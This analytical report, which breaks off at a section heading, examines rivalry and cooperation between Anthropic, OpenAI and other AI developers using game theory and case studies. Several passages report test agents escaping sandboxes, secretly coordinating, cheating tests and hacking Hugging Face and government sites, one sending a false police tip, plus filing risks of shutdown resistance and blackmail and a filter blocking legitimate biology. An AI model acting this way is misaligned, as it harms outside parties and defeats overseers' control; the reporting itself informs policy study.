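# Whether a safety-focused AI developer can criticise its rivals and still cooperate with them on shared risks

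## The rivalry between AI developers and the risks they share

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable. Five matter most here: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. They compete for customers, researchers and investors, but they also do a great deal of business with one another. When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceXAI and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on it over terms that run into 2029. That figure comes from Anthropic's share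 prospectus and is reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-focused developer, meaning one that gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for its existence. The label describes the company's stated aim, not its behaviour. Such a company justifies its existence partly by claiming that other developers are not careful enough, yet some of the dangers it worries about will shrink only if those developers also act to reduce them.

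### How Anthropic came out of OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen other employees, and they announced Anthropic in 2021. They left partly over safety. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies, and their account, republished by To Vima, gives at least as much space to power, credit and trust as to safety.

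There were disagreements of principle. In 2016 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued that the makers of such a powerful technology had to tell the whole American public what was coming; Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. In 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually connect them with the US government. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this idea to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei considered that close to treason and thought about quitting. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which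 do safety research and address the technology's dangers and opportunities. His ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. So even by Amodei's account, the difference was in the balance between the two, and the new company was always going to sell products.

The rivalry also has a personal history. Amodei was horrified by a round of layoffs in 2017, for which Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had drawn up the list of staff at Musk's request. He agreed to stay on after Sam Altman, who took over the leadership in 2018, promised that neither man would be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the same two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, and got angry when Brockman and Altman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him. When Amodei was promoted in November 2019, Altman wrote to the board that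 Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". This amounted to a limited agreement against criticism between colleagues who had to work together, and it lasted a few months. Then, at a meeting that ended in shouting, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. When asked at the end of 2020 to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

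Listeners today can always attribute Anthropic's criticism to mutual dislike, and the record supports that explanation well. The people have not changed much either, as Anthropic's seven co-founders still hold 50.1% of the votes after the listing, The Tech Portal reported. Listeners can also point to a commercial motive. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, Anthropic emphasised from early on the contrast between a reckless OpenAI and a principled, safety-first alternative. These motives don't make any given criticism false, but they make it harder for outsiders to take on trust.

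The rivalry has also affected what the companies release and when. Reuters reporters described one example in an account that The Indian Express carried in June 2026. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. When rumours of the project reached Altman in mid-November, he told staff to release a chatbot as fast as possible. Some OpenAI officials had been thinking of March 2023, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November, about two weeks after the order. The account relies on four unnamed people, so its details deserve some caution, but it fits the wider argument in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) that the split between the two companies produced a race-like dynamic.

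### Three risks that cross company lines

A shared risk is a harm that one developer can cause and that others, or the public, also bear.

The most familiar shared risk is misuse. Anthropic's prospectus lists cyberattacks and biological weapons among the possible misuses of its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also cites a case that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, and succeeded in a few cases. Misuse is a shared risk because an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so if Claude refuses, the attacker can try another model. Anthropic acknowledges in the same filing that other developers may not adopt similar measures and that its own approach may not fully mitigate the remaining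 risks.

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The possibilities Anthropic lists for investors include models that resist shutdown, blackmail people to keep running, or gain access to other organisations' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The people harmed by one developer's mistake in such cases may never have bought anything from it.

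The remaining risk is political. An incident at one company can bring distrust or regulation on all of them, because outsiders cannot easily tell the companies apart and so judge them as a group. A good deal of evidence for this emerged in 2026.

In July of that year OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own, with reduced safeguards and inside environments that should have cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way out, passed messages to one another through an improvised message board on the company's internal systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without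 knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and added that many other developers' models would soon be as capable. The most relevant detail for rivals is that one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their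 own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed signals of May and June were therefore outside the scope of their review.

Anthropic also reported agents that escaped their testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* noted. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) added "other tech companies" to the list. In the autumn, OpenAI disclosed that its models had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of US government bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it said they had compromised nothing, as Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,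 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it emerged that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites and that one had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest chronology of the investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September. A senior official said it was industry-wide and covered Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which both companies had used to analyse their incidents. On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand for information more than 50 pages long. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received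 similar demands. Separately, a federal task force co-chaired by the FTC's chairman ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company.

The FTC subpoenas are only partial evidence that one company's accident affects the others, because Anthropic had incidents of its own and the FTC had reason to look at it whatever OpenAI had done. The task force's order is better evidence of spillover, since it binds companies whether or not they have had an incident. The available polling also doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that 64% of US adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center that AI is developing "too fast". That is a judgement on the technology, and it is little evidence of how much any single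 incident changed people's opinions.

### Two games

Two simple models from game theory give different reasons why AI developers might not all take care, even if each suffers from the others' accidents.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to take care (longer testing, tighter isolation, later release) or cut corners, without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how well a developer does overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that cuts corners while its rival takes care gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, because it reaches the market first. If both take care, each gets the reward, R = 3. If both cut corners, each gets the punishment, P = 1. A developer that takes care while its rival cuts corners gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

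| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cutting corners whether B takes care (5 against 3) or cuts corners too (1 against 0). B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and get 1, although each would get 3 if both took care. Trust doesn't help, because a developer gains the most from cutting corners when it is certain that its rival will take care.

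Cutting corners against a careful rival could bring only 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, if the resulting accidents, lawsuits and lost customers outweighed the lead. The game would then be an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to take care if the other does.

| Assurance game | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts corners** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

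Each developer now does better to take care if the other does (3 against 2), but still does better to cut corners if the other does (1 against 0). Mutual care and mutual corner-cutting are therefore both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. Taking care then brings A 3*p* on average, and cutting corners brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so taking care is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking care also brings 3*p*, but cutting corners brings 1 + 4*p*, which is higher at every value of *p*.

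The prisoner's dilemma therefore needs enforcement. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 2 every time a developer cut corners would make care the better choice whatever its rival did. Public criticism could be part of such a penalty if it drove away enough customers or staff, or drew enough attention from regulators. The assurance game needs trust, and criticism affects it by changing *p*. Suppose A thinks it 60% likely that B is careful, and a third developer's public attack on B lowers that to 40%. A now cuts corners, and B will too once it expects this, even if the attack was unfair and B had been careful. If the attack was accurate, it has saved A from being careful while B cut corners. If B can answer the attack with proof of its precautions, *p* may end up above 60%.

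The rush to release ChatGPT does not show whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both games the best reply to a rival that you expect to hurry is to hurry. The games differ in how a developer behaves when it is confident its rivals will hold back, and frontier developers have seldom had grounds for that confidence. Developers' statements are weak evidence too. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence in their safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, that is a promise to be careful whatever anyone else does, which is not the best reply to a careless rival in either game. The 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown would fit an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma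 would also like its rivals to slow down.

Which model fits probably depends on the issue. Getting a product out first looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping test agents off other people's servers looks more like an assurance game, because a failure embarrasses the company responsible and gains it nothing. Both models assume that a developer knows its own move. In the summer of 2026, the people responding to trouble at OpenAI did not know what their own agents had been doing for weeks, and a competitor would have known less.

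Whether criticism helps or harms cooperation depends on the kind of criticism, its target, the channel used, and the kind of cooperation sought. A technical paper that documents a flaw in a rival's model differs from a chief executive's attack on another chief executive's honesty, and swapping warnings about security holes takes much less trust than agreeing to slow down together.

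## Kinds of public criticism and when a competitor is believed

Public criticism of a rival is a claim, made or leaked where outsiders can see it, that the rival has fallen short of some standard. These claims differ in four ways that affect whether people believe them and how the rival reacts.

A critic can attack conduct or motive. Saying that a company released a model without publishing its safety tests is criticism of conduct, and the company can answer it by publishing the tests. Amodei criticised motive when he explained why he had left OpenAI. He said in an interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, that it doesn't work to serve someone "whose motivations are not sincere". No document could settle whether a person is sincere, and the accused person has no obvious way to make amends.

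A critic can also name the target or leave the audience to guess. In May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco reading "The one without all the drama". According to *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026), many people took this as a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Veiled criticism lets the critic deny meaning anyone in particular and spares the target having to reply, but it is also harder to check. In November 2026 Amodei complained that certain AI chiefs repeat slogans about human control without changing anything in their products, according to an AFP report carried in Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*. Readers who don't know which chiefs he meant can't check whether their products have changed.

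A claim is checkable if an outsider can find out whether it is true without relying on the critic's word. This can change over time. OpenAI's attack on Anthropic's revenue figures was impossible to check when it leaked, but six months later anyone could make a fair attempt with basic arithmetic.

Lastly, criticisms differ in purpose. A critic may want to inform people, win customers, or sanction the rival, meaning penalise it for breaking a standard. Outsiders have to infer the purpose, and it's often a mixture. A rough test is what the critic wants to happen next. A critic that wants to sanction a company for not publishing safety tests should be pleased when the company publishes them, and should say so, while one that was using the omission to sell its own product loses a selling point.

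People also often hear criticism when a company discloses a risk or advocates a rule, and sometimes they are right. A company that discloses a risk, as Anthropic did at length in its prospectus, describes a danger without accusing anyone of behaving badly. A company that advocates a rule asks for a limit on everyone, itself included, as Amodei did in a June 2026 essay arguing that the government should have the power to block the release of AI models. But a disclosure can imply that only the speaker is being careful, and a rule can restrict some companies much more than others. Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would affect Anthropic very little because it doesn't release its models that way. In the summer of 2026, a dispute over such models added to the company's isolation. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) attributed the hostility partly to style,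 because Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even where the two companies' positions were similar.

### Three cases

Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 contain at least five claims. Classifying each claim separately helps, because a single post or memo can mix a sound complaint with an unprovable one.

| Claim | Conduct or motive | Target | Checkable at the time | Likely main purpose |
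|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report | Conduct | Named | Yes | Inform, sanction |
| Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude | Conduct | Veiled | In part | Win customers |
| Anthropic is dishonest and authoritarian | Both | Named | In part | Sanction |
| Anthropic overstates its revenue by about $8 billion | Conduct | Named | No | Win customers |
| Anthropic's story rests on fear and rule by elites | Motive | Named | No | Win customers |

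**xAI's missing report.** In early July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". A day later xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the developer's report on its pre-release tests and their results. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least assessed their models and documented the results. TechCrunch reported the posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025).

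Anyone could confirm the central claim, that xAI had published no report, by looking for one. The critics also suggested that xAI had done no testing, which was probably more than they could know. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though it had not published the results.

xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4, dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. This looks like a success for public criticism, and it may have been one, but there are other explanations. At the end of July xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which gave it a separate reason to write things down. Grok's outburst had also made news around the world. Nobody outside xAI can say how much the two researchers contributed.

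In February 2026 Anthropic spent millions of dollars on satirical Super Bowl advertisements with titles such as "Deception" and "Betrayal". In them, an adviser standing in for a chatbot interrupts personal advice to pitch a product. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI had recently announced plans to sell advertising inside ChatGPT. Goldman reported that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, insisted on television that the campaign wasn't about "any other company other than us". That is hard to take seriously, because most viewers who followed the industry would have thought only of OpenAI.

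The tagline's first claim was true, because OpenAI had said so itself. The second was a promise about Anthropic's own future, which nobody could verify at the time. Anthropic has kept it so far. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan to sell ads in the prospectus the company filed that October. But the spots also implied that ChatGPT would slip sales pitches into its advice, when OpenAI had promised to label ads and keep them separate from the answers. Altman called the campaign funny but "clearly dishonest", and his complaint had some merit on this point, because the exaggeration worked as satire but misdescribed OpenAI's announced policy.

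His own reply went much further. In a 421-word post he accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" and called it an "authoritarian company" for blocking other companies from using its model, according to Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry*. He also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". The blocking and the prices are conduct that people can look up, but neither could establish that Anthropic is "authoritarian", which is a judgement about its character. The argument then spread to people who had little to do with it. Pranksters circulated fake headlines about changes to OpenAI's Super Bowl ad, and OpenAI's president and marketing chief spent time denying them.

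Goldman saw the episode as a change of tone. Until then, OpenAI had avoided naming Anthropic, and Anthropic had mostly talked about its own principles.

On 12 April 2026, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, sent staff a memo that The Verge later obtained. She accused Anthropic of accounting that makes its "revenue look bigger than it is", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was then a reported $30 billion, which OpenAI estimated was overstated by about $8 billion. Subtracting that amount put Anthropic at $22 billion, just behind OpenAI's own figure of around $24 billion, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* noted. Dresser also described Anthropic's story as one of fear and restriction, in which "a small group of elites" should control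 AI.

She was writing for her own colleagues, as Amodei was in a memo about OpenAI that also leaked. Internal memos tend to be blunter than press releases, and once they leak, the rival reads them too.

The accounting dispute is over whether a developer's revenue should include the cut kept by the cloud company that sells its product. If a customer buys $100 worth of Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists Amazon's cut as an expense. In comparable sales through Microsoft, OpenAI records only its own share. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* had already described this difference, following reporting by The Information, but outsiders couldn't judge the size of its effect. When the memo leaked, The Decoder noted that nobody could verify the claims independently because neither company was publicly traded. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic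 Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observed that such opaque figures are easy to attack. According to Enterprise DNA, Anthropic told CNBC that it was the principal in these sales, meaning the party responsible for delivering the product to the customer.

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about who the principal is. Neither method is necessarily wrong. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching methods would reduce its revenue by only 6–10%, compared with 27% for Dresser's figure of $8 billion.

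Anthropic's October prospectus allows a rough check. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The whole sales, marketing and partnership budget was only $120 million in that earlier period, so partner fees in the first half of 2026 must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion, or roughly 17% of revenue. Taking 17% off $30 billion leaves about $25 billion, level with OpenAI or slightly ahead.

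The calculation is rough because it applies a six-month average to a figure from April and assumes that OpenAI's method would remove every partner fee. Still, it suggests that Dresser was right about Anthropic's method and the direction of its effect but overstated the amount, while the anonymous source's figure was probably too low. Anthropic still books the partners' cut as a cost. By September its annualised revenue was above $65 billion, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion, so the choice of method no longer determined which company was ahead.

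### Why people discount what a competitor says

A company benefits from accusing a rival whether or not the accusation is true, so its accusation is weaker evidence than the same one from someone with no commercial interest.

Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a developer has skipped an important safety test. A rival would accuse it 90% of the time if it had, and 60% of the time if it hadn't, because the accusation is good for business either way. If the rival makes the accusation, the probability of a skipped test is 0.3 × 0.9 divided by (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%, nine points higher than before. Suppose instead that an independent tester would make the same accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The same calculation then gives 84%. The tester is far more believable because it seldom makes a false accusation, even though it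 reports real problems less often than the rival does.

Much of this gap can close when an accusation is easy to check. If outsiders can easily expose a false accusation and embarrass the rival, it may make the accusation in only 15% of the cases where it is false. The accusation then raises the probability that the charge is true from 30% to 72%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Barak and Marks could get a hearing despite working for xAI's competitors. Readers didn't have to take their word that the report was missing. The same reasoning partly explains why charges about motive do so little to persuade people who don't already believe them. A critic risks nothing by making such a charge, because nobody can show that it is false.

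Marketing researchers have studied a milder version of the problem for decades. *Comparative versus Noncomparative Advertising* (Grewal, Kavanoor, Fern and colleagues, 1997) pooled the results of earlier studies that tested advertisements comparing a brand with a competitor against ones that made no comparison. The comparative advertisements attracted more attention and made people more aware of the message and the brand. People found their source less believable and liked the advertisements less, but they had a more favourable attitude to the advertised brand and were more inclined to buy it. Some of these effects depended on the two brands' market positions and on whether the advertisement included something to make it more credible.

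So criticism can help a company commercially even when its audience only half believes it. If that carries over to AI, a developer's marketing department could reasonably count a campaign as a success even though it made the company's safety researchers a little less credible the next time they raised a serious concern about the same rival. The sales figures would not show that loss of credibility.

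The findings from these advertising studies may not carry over very well to AI developers. The studies are about ordinary advertising, where the worst outcome for a consumer is usually a disappointing purchase. They measured how audiences responded but not how the criticised firm behaved afterwards, which matters most for cooperation. Regulators and large corporate customers also have more time and more reason to check a claim than a television viewer does. Advertising law restrains the most extreme comparisons, so the claims in these studies were probably milder than a chief executive's posts on X.

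### Statements that cost the speaker something

A competitor can become more believable by doing or saying something that an insincere competitor would avoid. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants. Employers could treat a degree as evidence of ability because less able people found it harder to get one.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a reputation for taking safety seriously is worth 4 units of profit to an AI developer, and that delaying a risky model would cost it 6 in lost sales. An insincere developer doesn't delay, because 6 is more than 4. A sincere developer also cares about the harm the delay prevents, and values preventing it at 3. Its total benefit from delaying is 7, which is more than 6, so it delays. Outsiders who see a delay can therefore conclude that the developer is sincere.

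But if the reputation becomes worth 7, because big customers start choosing suppliers on safety, the insincere company delays too, and a delay no longer shows that a company is sincere. This is awkward for safety-focused developers, because the more customers reward safety, the less anyone can learn about a company's sincerity from watching it behave safely. The result is mostly good for the public, since the models get delayed in either case, but worse for a rival that wants to know whether the company would keep its word if doing so were no longer profitable.

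A signal must also be costly to the company that sends it, and the Super Bowl promise only weakly meets this condition. Goldman described OpenAI as having more than 800 million users and being far from profitable, and Anthropic as having many fewer users but a strong business selling to companies. Giving up advertising is a large sacrifice for a company with hundreds of millions of people using a free product, but it was a much smaller one for Anthropic.

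An admission against interest is a costly signal made in words. Courts sometimes accept second-hand evidence of a statement that damages the person who made it, on the theory that people don't usually say such things unless they believe them. Marks's remark that Anthropic's own releases had problems was a small example, and it made the rest of his post easier to believe. Anthropic went further when it reported, against its commercial interest, that a rival's model had done better than its own in safety tests.

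An admission deserves less credit when it tells people something they already know. In August 2026, Amodei was answering the charge that his warnings had turned the public against AI. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, "including Anthropic", was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is unusual for a chief executive to volunteer this shortly before a share sale, and he deserves some credit for it. But everyone could already see that AI had not cured cancer, and the admission helped him argue that his warnings were not to blame for the public's mood.

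The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the prospectus's accuracy, so the regulator has not certified the revenue figures. The figures are still more credible than a number in a leaked memo, because a company that misstates its accounts to investors can expect to be held liable in court.

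### The charge of hypocrisy

The commonest answer to Anthropic's criticism is that Anthropic does the same things. Some of the evidence for this is good.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or lose equity they had already earned. Anthropic benefited from the comparison for a few weeks. Then Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had non-disparagement agreements too, and that those who had signed them were not allowed to say so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had used such terms in some severance agreements, had recognised that they conflicted with its mission, and was removing them. He said that Anthropic would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns, and that it regretted that some agreements had been unclear about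 whether people could mention them. A former employee answered that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to mention it. The *‘Anthropic’ directory* kept by the writer Gwern lists the exchange under 2024.

This inconsistency was embarrassing, and it also probably made Anthropic look better against its rivals than it should have while the clauses were in force. Outsiders judge a company partly by what its former staff say, and if those people can't speak or even explain why they are silent, they appear content.

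The second item is Anthropic's promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, which it made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, sixteen days after the Super Bowl, dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

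A reasonable argument for the change is that in an assurance game the best reply is to be careful only if others are, and a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to somebody worse. But the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on anybody else. It gave rivals a reason to expect care from at least one company, and they have much less reason to expect it from a company that promises to hold back only when comfortably ahead. Anthropic seems to have settled on the new position. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that the company would accept independent evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

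**Calvin's list and Amodei's reply.** Both strands appeared together in October 2026, after the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI-policy group Encode, asked in effect what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things it had done. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* gives the list and Amodei's full reply.

Four of Calvin's points were about speed: an in-house team to design chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Anthropic's statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about the company's rules: the dropped pause commitment and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. The last three were about what Anthropic had told the government and the public. It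 had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. After the White House accord on AI in September, it had remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". And its draft bill would have overridden much state law while, in Calvin's view, setting a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

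Nearly all of this is named, checkable criticism of conduct, and it came from someone who doesn't sell AI. Amodei called it constructive and honest. He treated the four points about speed as ordinary business that predated his public call to slow down, defended the two rule changes as necessary flexibility, and agreed that the last three matters could have been handled better. His answer was far more substantial than those Anthropic and OpenAI usually give each other, but one exchange isn't enough to tell how much of the difference came from Calvin's independence and how much from his politeness.

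Anthropic lost little by the admissions, since it had already retreated from the letter to Congress and the bill had already leaked. Most of Amodei's reply was a list of costly signals, things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. He argued that over the previous year these far outweighed the things on Calvin's list. Some of his examples are much stronger evidence than others.

The best example of Anthropic giving up business for safety is probably the filter that stops Claude from helping with biological weapons. It also blocks so much legitimate biology that biologists joke about it, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. This puts Anthropic at a disadvantage every day in a field where it wants customers, and users can confirm the blocking for themselves. Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China also loses Anthropic business, though the amount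 is unknown.

The delay of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, is harder to interpret. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, and that it probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead. But it supplied them to selected partners in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell how early it could have fully launched them. Supporting limits on chip exports to China annoys suppliers that Anthropic depends on, but it also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions on the list had been expensive but thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them.

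**Consistency and truth.** When people can check a claim, the critic's record has no bearing on whether it is true. Even if Calvin was right on all nine points, xAI had still released Grok 4 without a safety report. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one three months earlier, but Barak's complaint about xAI was accurate. Gizmodo was similarly amused that OpenAI, of all companies, objected to a small group controlling AI. That may have been hypocritical, but the objection is no weaker for coming from OpenAI.

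A critic's record matters when people have to rely on its word. If Anthropic says it saw alarming conduct by a rival but can't publish the evidence, its letter to Congress is a fair reason for caution. The record matters even more when the claim is about the critic's own future. The tagline "But not to Claude" is a promise, and the most relevant evidence about a company's promises is whether it kept earlier ones. Anthropic had just dropped the pause commitment, so a reader in late February 2026 had good reason to trust the tagline a little less.

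A critic's failure to meet its own standard can also suggest that the standard is unrealistic. If the company that argued hardest for unilateral pauses found that it couldn't keep a commitment to pause, then perhaps no company can under present competition, and it would be unfair to blame a rival for refusing to make the same commitment. Several developers, however, routinely publish safety reports and still compete, so a critic can fairly expect a rival to publish them, provided the critic is ready to be held to the same standard.

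## Forms of cooperation and the trust each one needs

In 2019, before Anthropic existed, three researchers tried to work out when competing AI developers would cooperate. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, both then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety even when all of them would be better off investing more. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in the two games described earlier:

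- **High trust:** a company thinks it likely that the others will cooperate (a higher *p*).
- **Shared upside:** cooperation by everyone is worth more (a higher *R*).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses less (a higher *S*).
- **Low advantage:** a company that exploits a cooperative rival gains less (a lower *T*).
- **Shared downside:** the result when nobody cooperates is worse (a lower *P*).

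Cooperating is the better choice when *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. With the assurance game's payoffs (*R* = 3, *T* = 2, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0), *p* has to be above one half. Raising *R* to 4 would lower that threshold to one third, and so would raising *S* to 0.5, lowering *T* to 1 or lowering *P* to 0.5.

Public criticism mostly damages trust. The other four conditions depend more on what the companies have agreed to do together, so two companies that regularly insult each other may still cooperate if neither can lose much by cooperating. The 2019 paper is mainly about companies keeping to high safety standards, but its conditions apply just as well to more ordinary joint work.

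### Publishing safety research

A company that publishes its safety research gives up very little. It loses some staff time and exclusive access to a result, and it may have to admit that its own models misbehave. Other researchers can try to reproduce the work, so they don't have to trust the company. Rivals can use the research without publishing any of their own, but this is a minor problem because publication is partly meant to make rival models safer. Attackers are a bigger worry, because they can use a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards.

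Hostility can hardly end this kind of cooperation, because there is no partner who could withdraw. A company can even publish research on its rivals' models. Anthropic described a project in which participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. The researchers used these scenarios to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which didn't depend on an exchange with the other developers.

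The weakness is that companies choose what to publish and when. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) says that a significant fraction of the work on testing models for dangerous tendencies is done inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. A participant in an online discussion headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggested that researchers could partly remedy this by showing sensitive work to other laboratories, which their company's lawyers and press officers might allow even if they would refuse to let the public see it.

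### Sharing threat information

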